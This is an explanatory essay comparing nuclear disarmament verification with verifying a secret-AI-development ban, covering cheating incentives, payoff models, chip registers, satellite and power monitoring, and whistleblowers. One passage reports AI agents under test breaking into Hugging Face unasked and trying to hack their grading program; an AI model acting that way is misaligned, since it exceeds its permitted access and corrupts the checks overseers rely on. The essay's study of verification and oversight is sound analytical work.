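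According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. That was 19 years after the country's first declaration, even though South Africa had produced material for only seven bombs and its government was keen to cooperate. Kelley attributes the delay mostly to accounting problems, such as drums of mixed waste, and not to fear that the weapons programme would return.

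### Could a nuclear power hide its last few warheads?

Most nuclear powers would be harder to check than South Africa if they disarmed, and the United States and Russia would be far harder because they made enormous amounts of bomb material during the Cold War. Bollfrass thinks the other seven nuclear-armed states have made so little that inspectors could confirm their declarations with great certainty. For the United States and Russia, he estimates that even thorough verification would leave an uncertainty of several hundred bombs' worth of material, so either could hide at least several dozen bombs or the material for them.

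A gap in the records of nuclear material does not necessarily mean that a usable weapon exists. Müller (2017) argues this in *Icon off the mark* against Schelling's remark about plutonium in a refrigerator. His argument also applies to Waltz, who thought that warheads were small enough to hide and move easily. Müller says no government would leave bomb material in a refrigerator, because the material would need guards and fences to keep thieves out, and these could attract inspectors' attention. To be ready to rebuild an arsenal, a government would also have to keep many experts and have them practise. Müller expects inspectors in a disarmed world to have much wider access than they do now, since states would not otherwise have given up their weapons.

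The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 300 people know, about as many as worked in South Africa's programme at its end, there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody talks within ten years. If only 20 know, the chance is 18 per cent. Müller's argument is therefore strong against a secret force that is ready for use, with crews, missiles and technicians, but weaker against a few warheads in a vault at an ordinary military base, which is closer to what Waltz had in mind.

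Some warheads would need more maintenance than others. Many modern designs use tritium, a gas that decays by half in about 12 years, so their owner would need fresh supplies. South Africa's bombs did not use tritium. They fired one piece of uranium into another, and the uranium would last indefinitely. A country that wanted to keep warheads in reserve for decades could choose a crude design like this, although it would be heavier and harder to put on a missile.

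Müller also doubts that the problem would arise as Schelling describes it. Governments that thought war likely enough to need nuclear weapons would never go to zero. They might stop at 50, 100 or several hundred. Those that went further would have spent years settling disputes and getting used to inspection. This is plausible for the governments that sign, but their successors might be much less friendly, as happened in Russia after 1992.

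The historical cases cannot settle the argument between Waltz and Müller, because the nuclear powers have never tried an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The cases all concern caps, limits on particular weapons, or promises never to acquire a bomb. The cheaters were also building something new, which left buildings, purchases, waste or test flights for others to find. None was a disarmed nuclear power that had kept back finished warheads.

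Inspectors have little practice even in checking the warheads that a state hands over. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that could do this without revealing secret designs. They declared the project a success but never put the equipment into use, according to Kelley.

Bollfrass endorses the physicist Steve Fetter's 1996 proposal that the nuclear powers exchange detailed histories of their warheads while they still have thousands and therefore little reason to lie about a few. Each could check the others' histories against old intelligence, such as a satellite photograph of warheads leaving a particular base on a particular day. A government preparing a false history would not know which photographs its rivals had kept. The United States and Russia have never exchanged such histories, and they no longer exchange even the more limited data that New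 START required.

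## What would a state gain by secretly breaking an AI agreement?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expects it would slow down or pause its work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. But in June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that carried on while others paused could take the lead.

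Goldstein (2026) quoted the remark in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He left out a few words, so the passage reads as if AI were harder to control than other technologies in every respect. Favaro and Clark made that comparison only about detecting violations, and they did not estimate how much a cheater would gain.

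In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, a New York Times interview from February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the problem with nuclear disarmament. He said the Cold War powers cut their missiles but never gave up nuclear weapons, and he thought giving them up would be very hard without "really reliable verification". He thought biological weapons were easier to renounce because they did not decide who won, and that even North Korea might sign a treaty to stop AI models from helping people make them. But he did not expect countries to agree to stop building more powerful models. He put the commercial value of the next model in the tens of trillions of dollars, and thought its military value could decide which country was the preeminent world power.

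Amodei's company sells AI, and he said in the same interview that he was no expert on international politics. His figures also estimate a powerful model's value to a country that could use it openly. A state cheating in secret would gain less in some ways and more in others.

### How long would a lead last?

A successful cheater under a zero agreement would be the only nuclear power, but under an AI capability agreement everyone would still have AI. The gain from cheating, *G*, would depend on how much better the secret system was than the best one the agreement permits, and how long that advantage lasted.

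In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that people who warn about a "lead" in AI seldom specify what they mean by it. He was replying to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard points out that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while another uses AI in more of its factories and hospitals. In his view, a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as launch cyberattacks on weapons and infrastructure that the victim can neither detect nor recover from.

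He adds that a company might release the best model in September and lose its lead in October. But under an agreement, rivals that complied could not overtake a cheater. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If a cheater kept up that pace for a year while everyone else stayed at the agreed limit, its systems could handle tasks eight times as long as the best permitted systems could. After discovering the violation, its rivals might need another year to reach the same level, and the cheater would have advanced further in that time.

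A state could also lose its whole lead quickly if a spy copied its secret model. The American national security site Lawfare notes that a model is computer code, which its holder can copy endlessly at no cost. By contrast, a state that lost one of Ford's sixteen hidden warheads to a thief would still have fifteen.

The main argument that a lead would last is that AI plays a growing role in building its successors. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. If each model speeds up work on the next, a cheater's lead could widen for as long as the cheating continued. A more extreme belief is that the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning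 AI that can match people at most intellectual work, wins the whole contest. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this belief as common among American policymakers and think tanks.

Most of *G* may depend on whether a government believes that a lead could become permanent. Suppose that a temporary lead is worth 10, that a permanent one is worth another 900, and that the cheater thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of making its lead permanent. *G* is then 10 + 0.1 × 900 = 100, the same as in the first nuclear example. The numbers are illustrative, but in this case nine tenths of the gain comes from an outcome the cheater considers unlikely. A government that ruled out a permanent lead would put *G* at 10.

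### Chips and staff that are already there

A state that cheats on an AI agreement may already have almost everything it needs, because lawful industry has bought the chips, built the data centres and hired the researchers. The added cost, *c*, would then be little more than electricity and the other work the chips could have done, whereas a state that hides finished warheads still has to pay to guard them. This holds only if the state can hide the cheating inside a permitted data centre, because building a secret one would cost far more.

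Forbidden research might be cheaper still. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 worth of compute, an expense any government could hide. However, people still chose the question and decided how to score the answers, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

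Setting the cost of cheating, *c*, at zero makes little difference when the gain, *G*, is large. With *G* at 100 and the loss if caught, *L*, at 10, the break-even detection probability *p*\* rises from 90 to 91 per cent. The change matters more for small violations. Under the high cap in the nuclear example, *G* was only 2, so a modest cost could deter cheating by itself. With no cost, *p*\* is 17 per cent, and the state will cheat unless others have at least a 17 per cent chance of catching it in time.

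Secrecy itself limits what a cheating state can gain, because the state cannot openly sell a model it denies having. Lawfare calls AI disarmament "a nonstarter" because countries would be giving up new medicines, inventions and immense wealth, but a state cheating in secret could get only part of this. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, a model that only a few officials and researchers may use is worth much less than its abilities suggest.

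In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Amodei said in The Circuit's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a television interview, that the decision "has hurt us enormously commercially", but also that the model had greatly accelerated research inside the company. Mythos was publicly known and selected organisations could use it, so a fully hidden model would earn even less, though it could still help its owner build the next one.

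A secret model would also avoid the main drawback of a secret bomb, that a state cannot threaten anyone with it without admitting it cheated. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of restricted use. A government could use a model like this to break into foreign networks, and the victims might discover the intrusion without learning that an AI model had found the way in. It could also use the model to design weapons or sift intelligence, so a hidden AI system could be useful every day, while a hidden warhead might be useful only in an emergency that never comes.

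### Would nuclear weapons limit what an AI lead could achieve?

An AI capability agreement would leave every nuclear arsenal in place, so the victim of cheating might still be able to destroy the cheater. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that this limits what any lead in AI can achieve. Winter-Levy gave the example of Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States can push Russia only so far, because Russia can threaten to escalate over anything it cares about enough.

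To escape this limit, a state would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate. Lalwani described three ways to do so. The state could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory attack.

Submarines are the main obstacle to a successful first strike. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar is of little use under water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might be able to find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the attacker would have to find them all at the same moment, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a country had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance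 of locating each one independently, the chance of locating all ten would be only 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, the attacker would still have about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one.

The other side would also respond, perhaps by jamming sensors or broadcasting recordings of a submarine to create decoys. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. Lalwani said that even if an American AI system appeared to have located all of China's weapons, the president would have to decide whether to believe the result.

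All this assumes that AI improves slowly enough for the other side to respond. Lalwani accepted that very rapid progress could change the calculation, and Winter-Levy did not rule out temporary windows of vulnerability. Something like such a window existed between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean.

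Others take the danger more seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that some advances in AI could rupture the balance of power and make a great-power war more likely. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China, and finds that "wonder weapons" developed after an AI breakthrough would make the race less stable. The model assumes such weapons are possible, so it is not evidence that anyone could build them. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

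Secrecy could help an attacker, because a country that does not know about a new system has no reason to prepare for it. But to hunt submarines or shoot down missiles, the cheater would need many sensors and interceptors as well as a clever model, and some of them would have to be in waters that its rival patrols. Rivals would probably notice this equipment even if they never found the model. Attacks on command networks would need much less equipment. Winter-Levy mentioned that AI might hack the systems a country uses to communicate with its submarines, and a model good at finding software flaws seems better suited to this than to searching the ocean.

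The formula shows how much depends on this debate. Suppose again that a temporary lead is worth 10 and a decisive one another 900, with *c* at zero and *L* at 10:

| Chance that the lead becomes decisive | Gain from cheating (*G*) | Break-even detection probability (*p*\*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 19 | 66% |
| 5% | 55 | 85% |
| 10% | 100 | 91% |

If Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right, the chance is probably near the top of the table when the rival has a secure nuclear force. That would make an AI agreement considerably easier to sustain than a zero agreement, though still not easy. But a state might value a temporary lead at more than 10, because it could use the lead to spy better, grow richer and win disputes that its rival does not consider worth a nuclear war. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would not have the protection that a secure nuclear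 force gives.

### What if the cheater lost control?

Unlike a hidden warhead, which stays in its vault until someone moves it, an AI system may do things its developers never intended. Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of AI systems.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, emphasises that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task, and that they also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Others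 may find this forecast too gloomy, but the incident is still good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents during its own test.

A secret project might be more dangerous than an open one. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, and a cheating state would be unlikely to do that. But if its rivals really had stopped, it would be under less pressure to rush, though the longer it took, the more likely it would be to get caught.

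The danger can be added to the formula. Let *q* be the chance that an undetected project ends in a disaster that costs the cheater 400. With *G* at 100, the average value of an undetected project falls to

(1 − *q*) × 100 − 400*q* = 100 − 500*q*.

With *c* at zero and *L* at 10, as before, the results are as follows. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of disaster (*q*) | Average value if undetected | Break-even detection probability (*p*\*) |
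|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 91% |
| 5% | 75 | 88% |
| 10% | 50 | 83% |
| 15% | 25 | 71% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% |

A state that sees a 20 per cent chance of ruin has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching. A smaller risk deters much less. At 10 per cent, the state would still cheat unless others had an 83 per cent chance of finding out in time. A smaller prize lowers the risk needed to deter cheating. If the state expected only a temporary lead worth 10, a 2.4 per cent chance of the same ruin would be enough.

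### Is restraint in each country's own interest?

If secretly breaking an AI agreement could cause a disaster that ruins both countries, each has a reason to comply that has no close equivalent in the nuclear case. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for the United States and for China individually.

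Whether this is so depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose that one costs both countries 400, whichever of them causes it. If A cheats alone and avoids disaster, it gains 100 and B loses 100. If both cheat and avoid disaster, neither gains anything. If both comply, each gets zero. Leaving detection aside, A's average payoffs are:

| Chance of disaster per project | A cheats, B complies | A complies, B cheats | Both cheat | A's best choice |
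|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | −130 | −76 | Cheat, whatever B does |
| 22% | −10 | −166 | −157 | Do the same as B |
| 30% | −50 | −190 | −204 | Comply, whatever B does |

With these payoffs, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent, and in a stag hunt when it is between 20 and 25 per cent. Above 25 per cent, A should comply even if it knows that B is cheating, because a second dangerous project would add more risk than it removed.

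*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that pausing can become the best choice for both countries if even the loser's AI could cause a disaster. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions, but treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

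There is also a case for restraint that does not depend on disaster. A March 2025 Lawfare article argued that the closer a race is, the more sense a truce makes. In a close race, each country runs a serious risk of losing, whereas the balance of power survives if both obtain transformative AI at about the same time.

The usual reply is that governments may fear defeat as much as disaster. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, all states share the danger of extinction but only the winner gains supremacy, so states will race even when a catastrophe is likely. The example can test this if falling behind is scored at −400 for A, the same as the disaster itself. Complying while B cheats then always yields −400, while cheating as well yields −204 when the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, so A would now rather cheat if B does. If B complies, A still does better to comply, because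 cheating alone would yield −50, so fear of defeat turns the game back into a stag hunt.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly considers restraint rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Martin and Kelly think governments can provide this confidence, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on the development of advanced AI can be verified and independently audited.

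The level of hostility between the countries also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states competing over a risky technology. In the model, when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses the technology before it is safe only if it catches up with the leader. The paper contrasts this with the case of highly hostile rivals.

A harder problem arises if the two governments disagree about the chance of disaster. If one puts it at 25 per cent and the other at 5, the first has no wish to cheat, but the second would cheat unless it had an 88 per cent chance of being caught in time. Nobody can measure the true figure, and new evidence can change people's minds. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it would be completely rational for both sides to keep pushing ahead unless there was very strong evidence of danger. By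 September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

Each government may also think it can manage the risk better than its rival can. In the passage that Bauschard criticises, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". A Chinese official might say the same about the Americans. If a government believed that better safety methods had cut its chance of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent, a project that had been worth nothing would become worth 50. Progress in AI safety could therefore make cheating more tempting while making each secret project less dangerous.

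## Could secret AI development be detected?

A state with much to gain from breaking an AI agreement may still comply if it expects others to find out in time. Most proposals for detecting cheating start with chips, because inspectors might count them much as they count uranium and plutonium. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls compute the ingredient of AI most like uranium, but also describes how the two differ.

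### How far are chips like bomb material?

At least ten states have produced material for nuclear bombs, but advanced AI chips come from far fewer places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. (A GPU is the kind of chip most often used for AI.) Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip.

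Chips are also easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted directly. Uranium has to be measured, and small measuring errors at South Africa's enrichment plants could have hidden enough uranium for a bomb.

Using AI chips on a large scale takes far more space and power than hiding a few warheads, which need only a guarded vault. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, which compare them with the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

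The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker once the chips are running, because their use is harder to inspect. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and bombs need much higher enrichment than most power reactors. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical trace, so an inspector visiting a data centre cannot see whether its chips have done permitted or forbidden work. In Iran, inspectors could still find uranium particles more than 15 years later, but a chip that finished a forbidden training run last month looks the same as any other. Help Net Security draws a similar contrast with inspectors under the INF Treaty, who could tell missiles apart by measuring neutrons.

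Lawful use of AI chips is also much more widespread than lawful use of highly enriched uranium. Daley compares AI with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large group of chips might serve both customers and military intelligence on the same day. Few buildings hold highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can scrutinise each one, but they cannot treat every data centre as suspicious.

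Finally, a forbidden training run produces a model that is stored as a file, so the state may already have copied it elsewhere by the time inspectors find the secret data centre and remove the chips. Removing the uranium from a secret enrichment plant, by contrast, deprives the state of its bomb material.

On balance, new chips look easier to control than uranium, but their use is much harder to check. An agreement that banned chips altogether could rely heavily on the nuclear model, while one that allowed millions of them for ordinary business would need methods that nuclear inspectors never had to develop.

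### Keeping a register of chips

In a paper, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory split the job of enforcing a compute limit into three tasks. Inspectors have to track new chips from the factory, find undeclared existing chips, and make sure known chips are used only for permitted work. The two researchers sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals by these tasks and found that most attention had gone to supervising known chips.

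The factory would enter each new chip in a register, and further entries would follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored building. Transfers to buyers outside the system would be refused without a special reason. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, since so few factories would have to close. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, at least technically. They did not assess legal or commercial obstacles, which could be serious because most of the world's supply depends on one company in Taiwan.

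No international register of AI chips exists. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It matched only about 15 per cent to specific buildings. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments that required owners to declare their chips would do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

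If a register accounted for 99 per cent of 20.2 million AI chips, about 200,000 would be missing, enough to fill twenty sites of 10,000. Some would be broken, some would be in small companies' cupboards, and some might be in a secret data centre. Former nuclear powers would have the same problem with old plutonium, and plutonium made in the 1950s is still usable. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the gap in the register would matter less each year if no new chips went missing.

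### Searching by satellite and power use

Governments can search for undeclared sites by looking for unusual buildings and unusual demand for electricity. They can use satellites without permission from the state they are observing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided that nobody is trying to hide them.

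This is mostly because a site of this size has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually takes large cooling towers or chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of big ones beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

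The figure of 10,000 rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses are too few to determine the true limit from, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than any published method can. But they also cannot rule out that a state that tried hard could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest of these to be difficult to hide.

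Electricity records have a different weakness, since many other customers also use a lot of power. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a method of spotting forbidden training wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites, checking 1,000 of them would produce 50 false alarms, few enough for inspectors to visit every flagged site, but checking 20,000 would produce 1,000.

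Nobody knows whether 5 per cent is realistic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Climate simulations, financial models and cryptocurrency mines can all produce similar power demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

### Checking what known chips are doing

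Inspectors would have a much better chance at sites they knew about. They could live near a data centre, install cameras, question staff and look at the machines. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues optimistically that if inspectors could also use AI to search company data, an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide, much as air-traffic controllers would notice an unapproved take-off. This seems plausible for large runs at declared sites, but it does not help with undeclared sites.

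A company or government might also refuse to show inspectors everything, because its computers hold customers' data, trade secrets and perhaps military work. Much research therefore aims to find records that could prove a narrow claim, such as that a set of chips ran finished models and did not train any, while revealing little else.

Some records exist already. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, note how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they have to send bills. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods and rated how close each was to use. The ratings for those that monitor chips were:

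| Method | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and equipment records | Usable now | They leave out computers that companies own and run themselves |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | It cannot identify AI training without other evidence |
| Software that recognises training from power, network and chip activity | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deception |
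| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs engineering, but no basic research | Companies would have to share information |
| Meters built into chips to count calculations | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

In one set of tests, recognition software identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time, but the conditions were cooperative, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software would work against a state trying to fool it.

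Chip meters would be the closest equivalent to the seals and instruments that the IAEA leaves in nuclear plants. In one design, thousands of circuits on each chip would hold an allowance that fell as the chip calculated, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the meter would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ammann and collaborators have proposed another design, in which a separate processor in a sealed case monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip and blocks forbidden work.

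Neither would help soon. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that getting the meters into enough chips would take another four, or five and a half to eight years in all. The H100 has counters that record its calculations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari found that the methods a treaty would need most were generally the least developed. Ansari also argues that a treaty should require meters that show evidence of tampering, as IAEA equipment does, because no meter could withstand every attack by a determined state.

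A method that reruns a sample of the work might be ready earlier. A device on the network cables would copy or fingerprint the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would declare which program had produced each output, and a second set of chips, trusted by both sides, would rerun a random selection of the work. If the outputs didn't match, inspectors would ask why. If the chips reran 1 per cent of all pieces of work and the operator had lied about 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one lie would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The second set of chips could therefore be small, and it could report whether the results matched without showing anyone the data.

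The forum post *if you can't trust then verify* suggests using glass optical parts as the boundary between the two sides, so that their electronics never touch. An optical cable would carry every request into the building, and a splitter would send a copy to each side's own computers. Outgoing data would be split the same way. The idea is still at an early stage.

Engineers have begun to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which reruns work on one rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site where another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack verification equipment and publish what goes wrong. Amodo has an interest in the technology's success, but it doesn't present either project as ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026),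 a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would allow some of them to be switched back on.

A company's own records of its computing could be a cheaper place to start. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing and publish how much goes to making models more capable and how much to serving customers. They do not think the basic version could withstand deliberate cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Even that error might hide a lot of computing. If a company had a million H100-equivalents and misreported what 6 per cent of them were doing, those 60,000 could perform 10²⁶ calculations in 48 days.

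### Spies, whistleblowers and checks on research

Tips from national intelligence agencies led to most of the IAEA investigations of secret sites that Baker reviewed, and they would probably matter at least as much in a search for undeclared data centres.

Some forbidden work would not need a large data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the research ideas behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these ideas with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the most advanced models eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

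Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper lists 28 measures for checking compliance with limits on AI research. It divides them into four groups and ranks them only within each group, by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

| What the measures address | Number | Ranked first | Ranked last |
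|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations that might do forbidden research | 12 | AI systems that review their code | Controlled workplaces without personal devices |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Allowing chips to run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous AI and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

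Five of the 28, including all three in the last group, would make violations less likely without producing evidence about compliance. Governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work fairly easily. Checking chip use mostly requires more research.

Reviewing training runs can help expose secret projects when they try to expand. A small hidden laboratory might discover a better training method but lack the chips to use it fully. If it ran the method in a large declared data centre, reviewers could see that the code contained something new. They could not stop a state that also had a large hidden data centre, which is why Scher considers undiscovered data centres the hardest problem.

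Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and copying an American scheme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. That scheme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a year, as in the earlier nuclear example, a project with 300 staff has a 26 per cent chance of exposure within a year. If rewards and asylum raise each person's chance to 1 per cent, the project's chance rises to 95 per cent.

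The number of people involved matters as much as their willingness to talk. With 20 staff and the same rewards, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Perhaps tens of thousands of experts can advance the most capable AI models today, so governments could monitor many of them. But AI systems already do part of the research. Once they can do nearly all of it, a secret project will need chips and very few people, and the most promising source of tips will start to shrink. If an agreement were made early, more people would be in a position to report cheating.

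Several kinds of evidence are more likely to expose a secret project than any one alone, provided they do not all miss the same projects. Suppose satellites, whistleblowers and financial records each have an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a project within a year. Their combined chance is 78 per cent. In the earlier example, that would deter a state that expected only a temporary lead (where *p*\* was 50 per cent), but not one that saw a 10 per cent chance of a decisive lead (where *p*\* was 91 per cent). The real combined figure would be lower because the three chances are not independent: a small project is harder to detect by any of these means.

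*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about developers who train a model across several sites instead of in one large data centre. It finds that technical countermeasures alone are not enough and are falling further short. Chip registers combined with whistleblower programmes, conventional intelligence and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any suspect site, would make it possible to monitor such projects again. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members the right to demand a challenge inspection, but according to Scher, none has ever done so. Members of an AI agreement could easily have the same right and be just as reluctant to use it.

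### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

If the limit on training runs stayed at 10²⁶ calculations, developers would still learn to do more with the runs it permitted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ calculations now will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years.

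The table shows how long it would take to reach that result with chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second but run at 40 per cent of that speed.

| Years from now | Calculations needed | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 32 hours | 13 days |

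At first, a state would need a site big enough for satellites to find, and would have to run it for most of a year. Two years later, it could get the same result in under three months from a site a tenth of the size. Better methods would therefore make the threshold less effective and hidden data centres harder to find. Better chips would add to the problem, because more computing power would fit into a 10-megawatt building.

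A fixed threshold for training compute may already be too high. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Many took considerably fewer. Outsiders had generally thought the number was higher. The chips a company owns limit how much training it can do, but outsiders cannot tell from the chips alone how the company divided them between training, experiments and customers.

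According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point for a California law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

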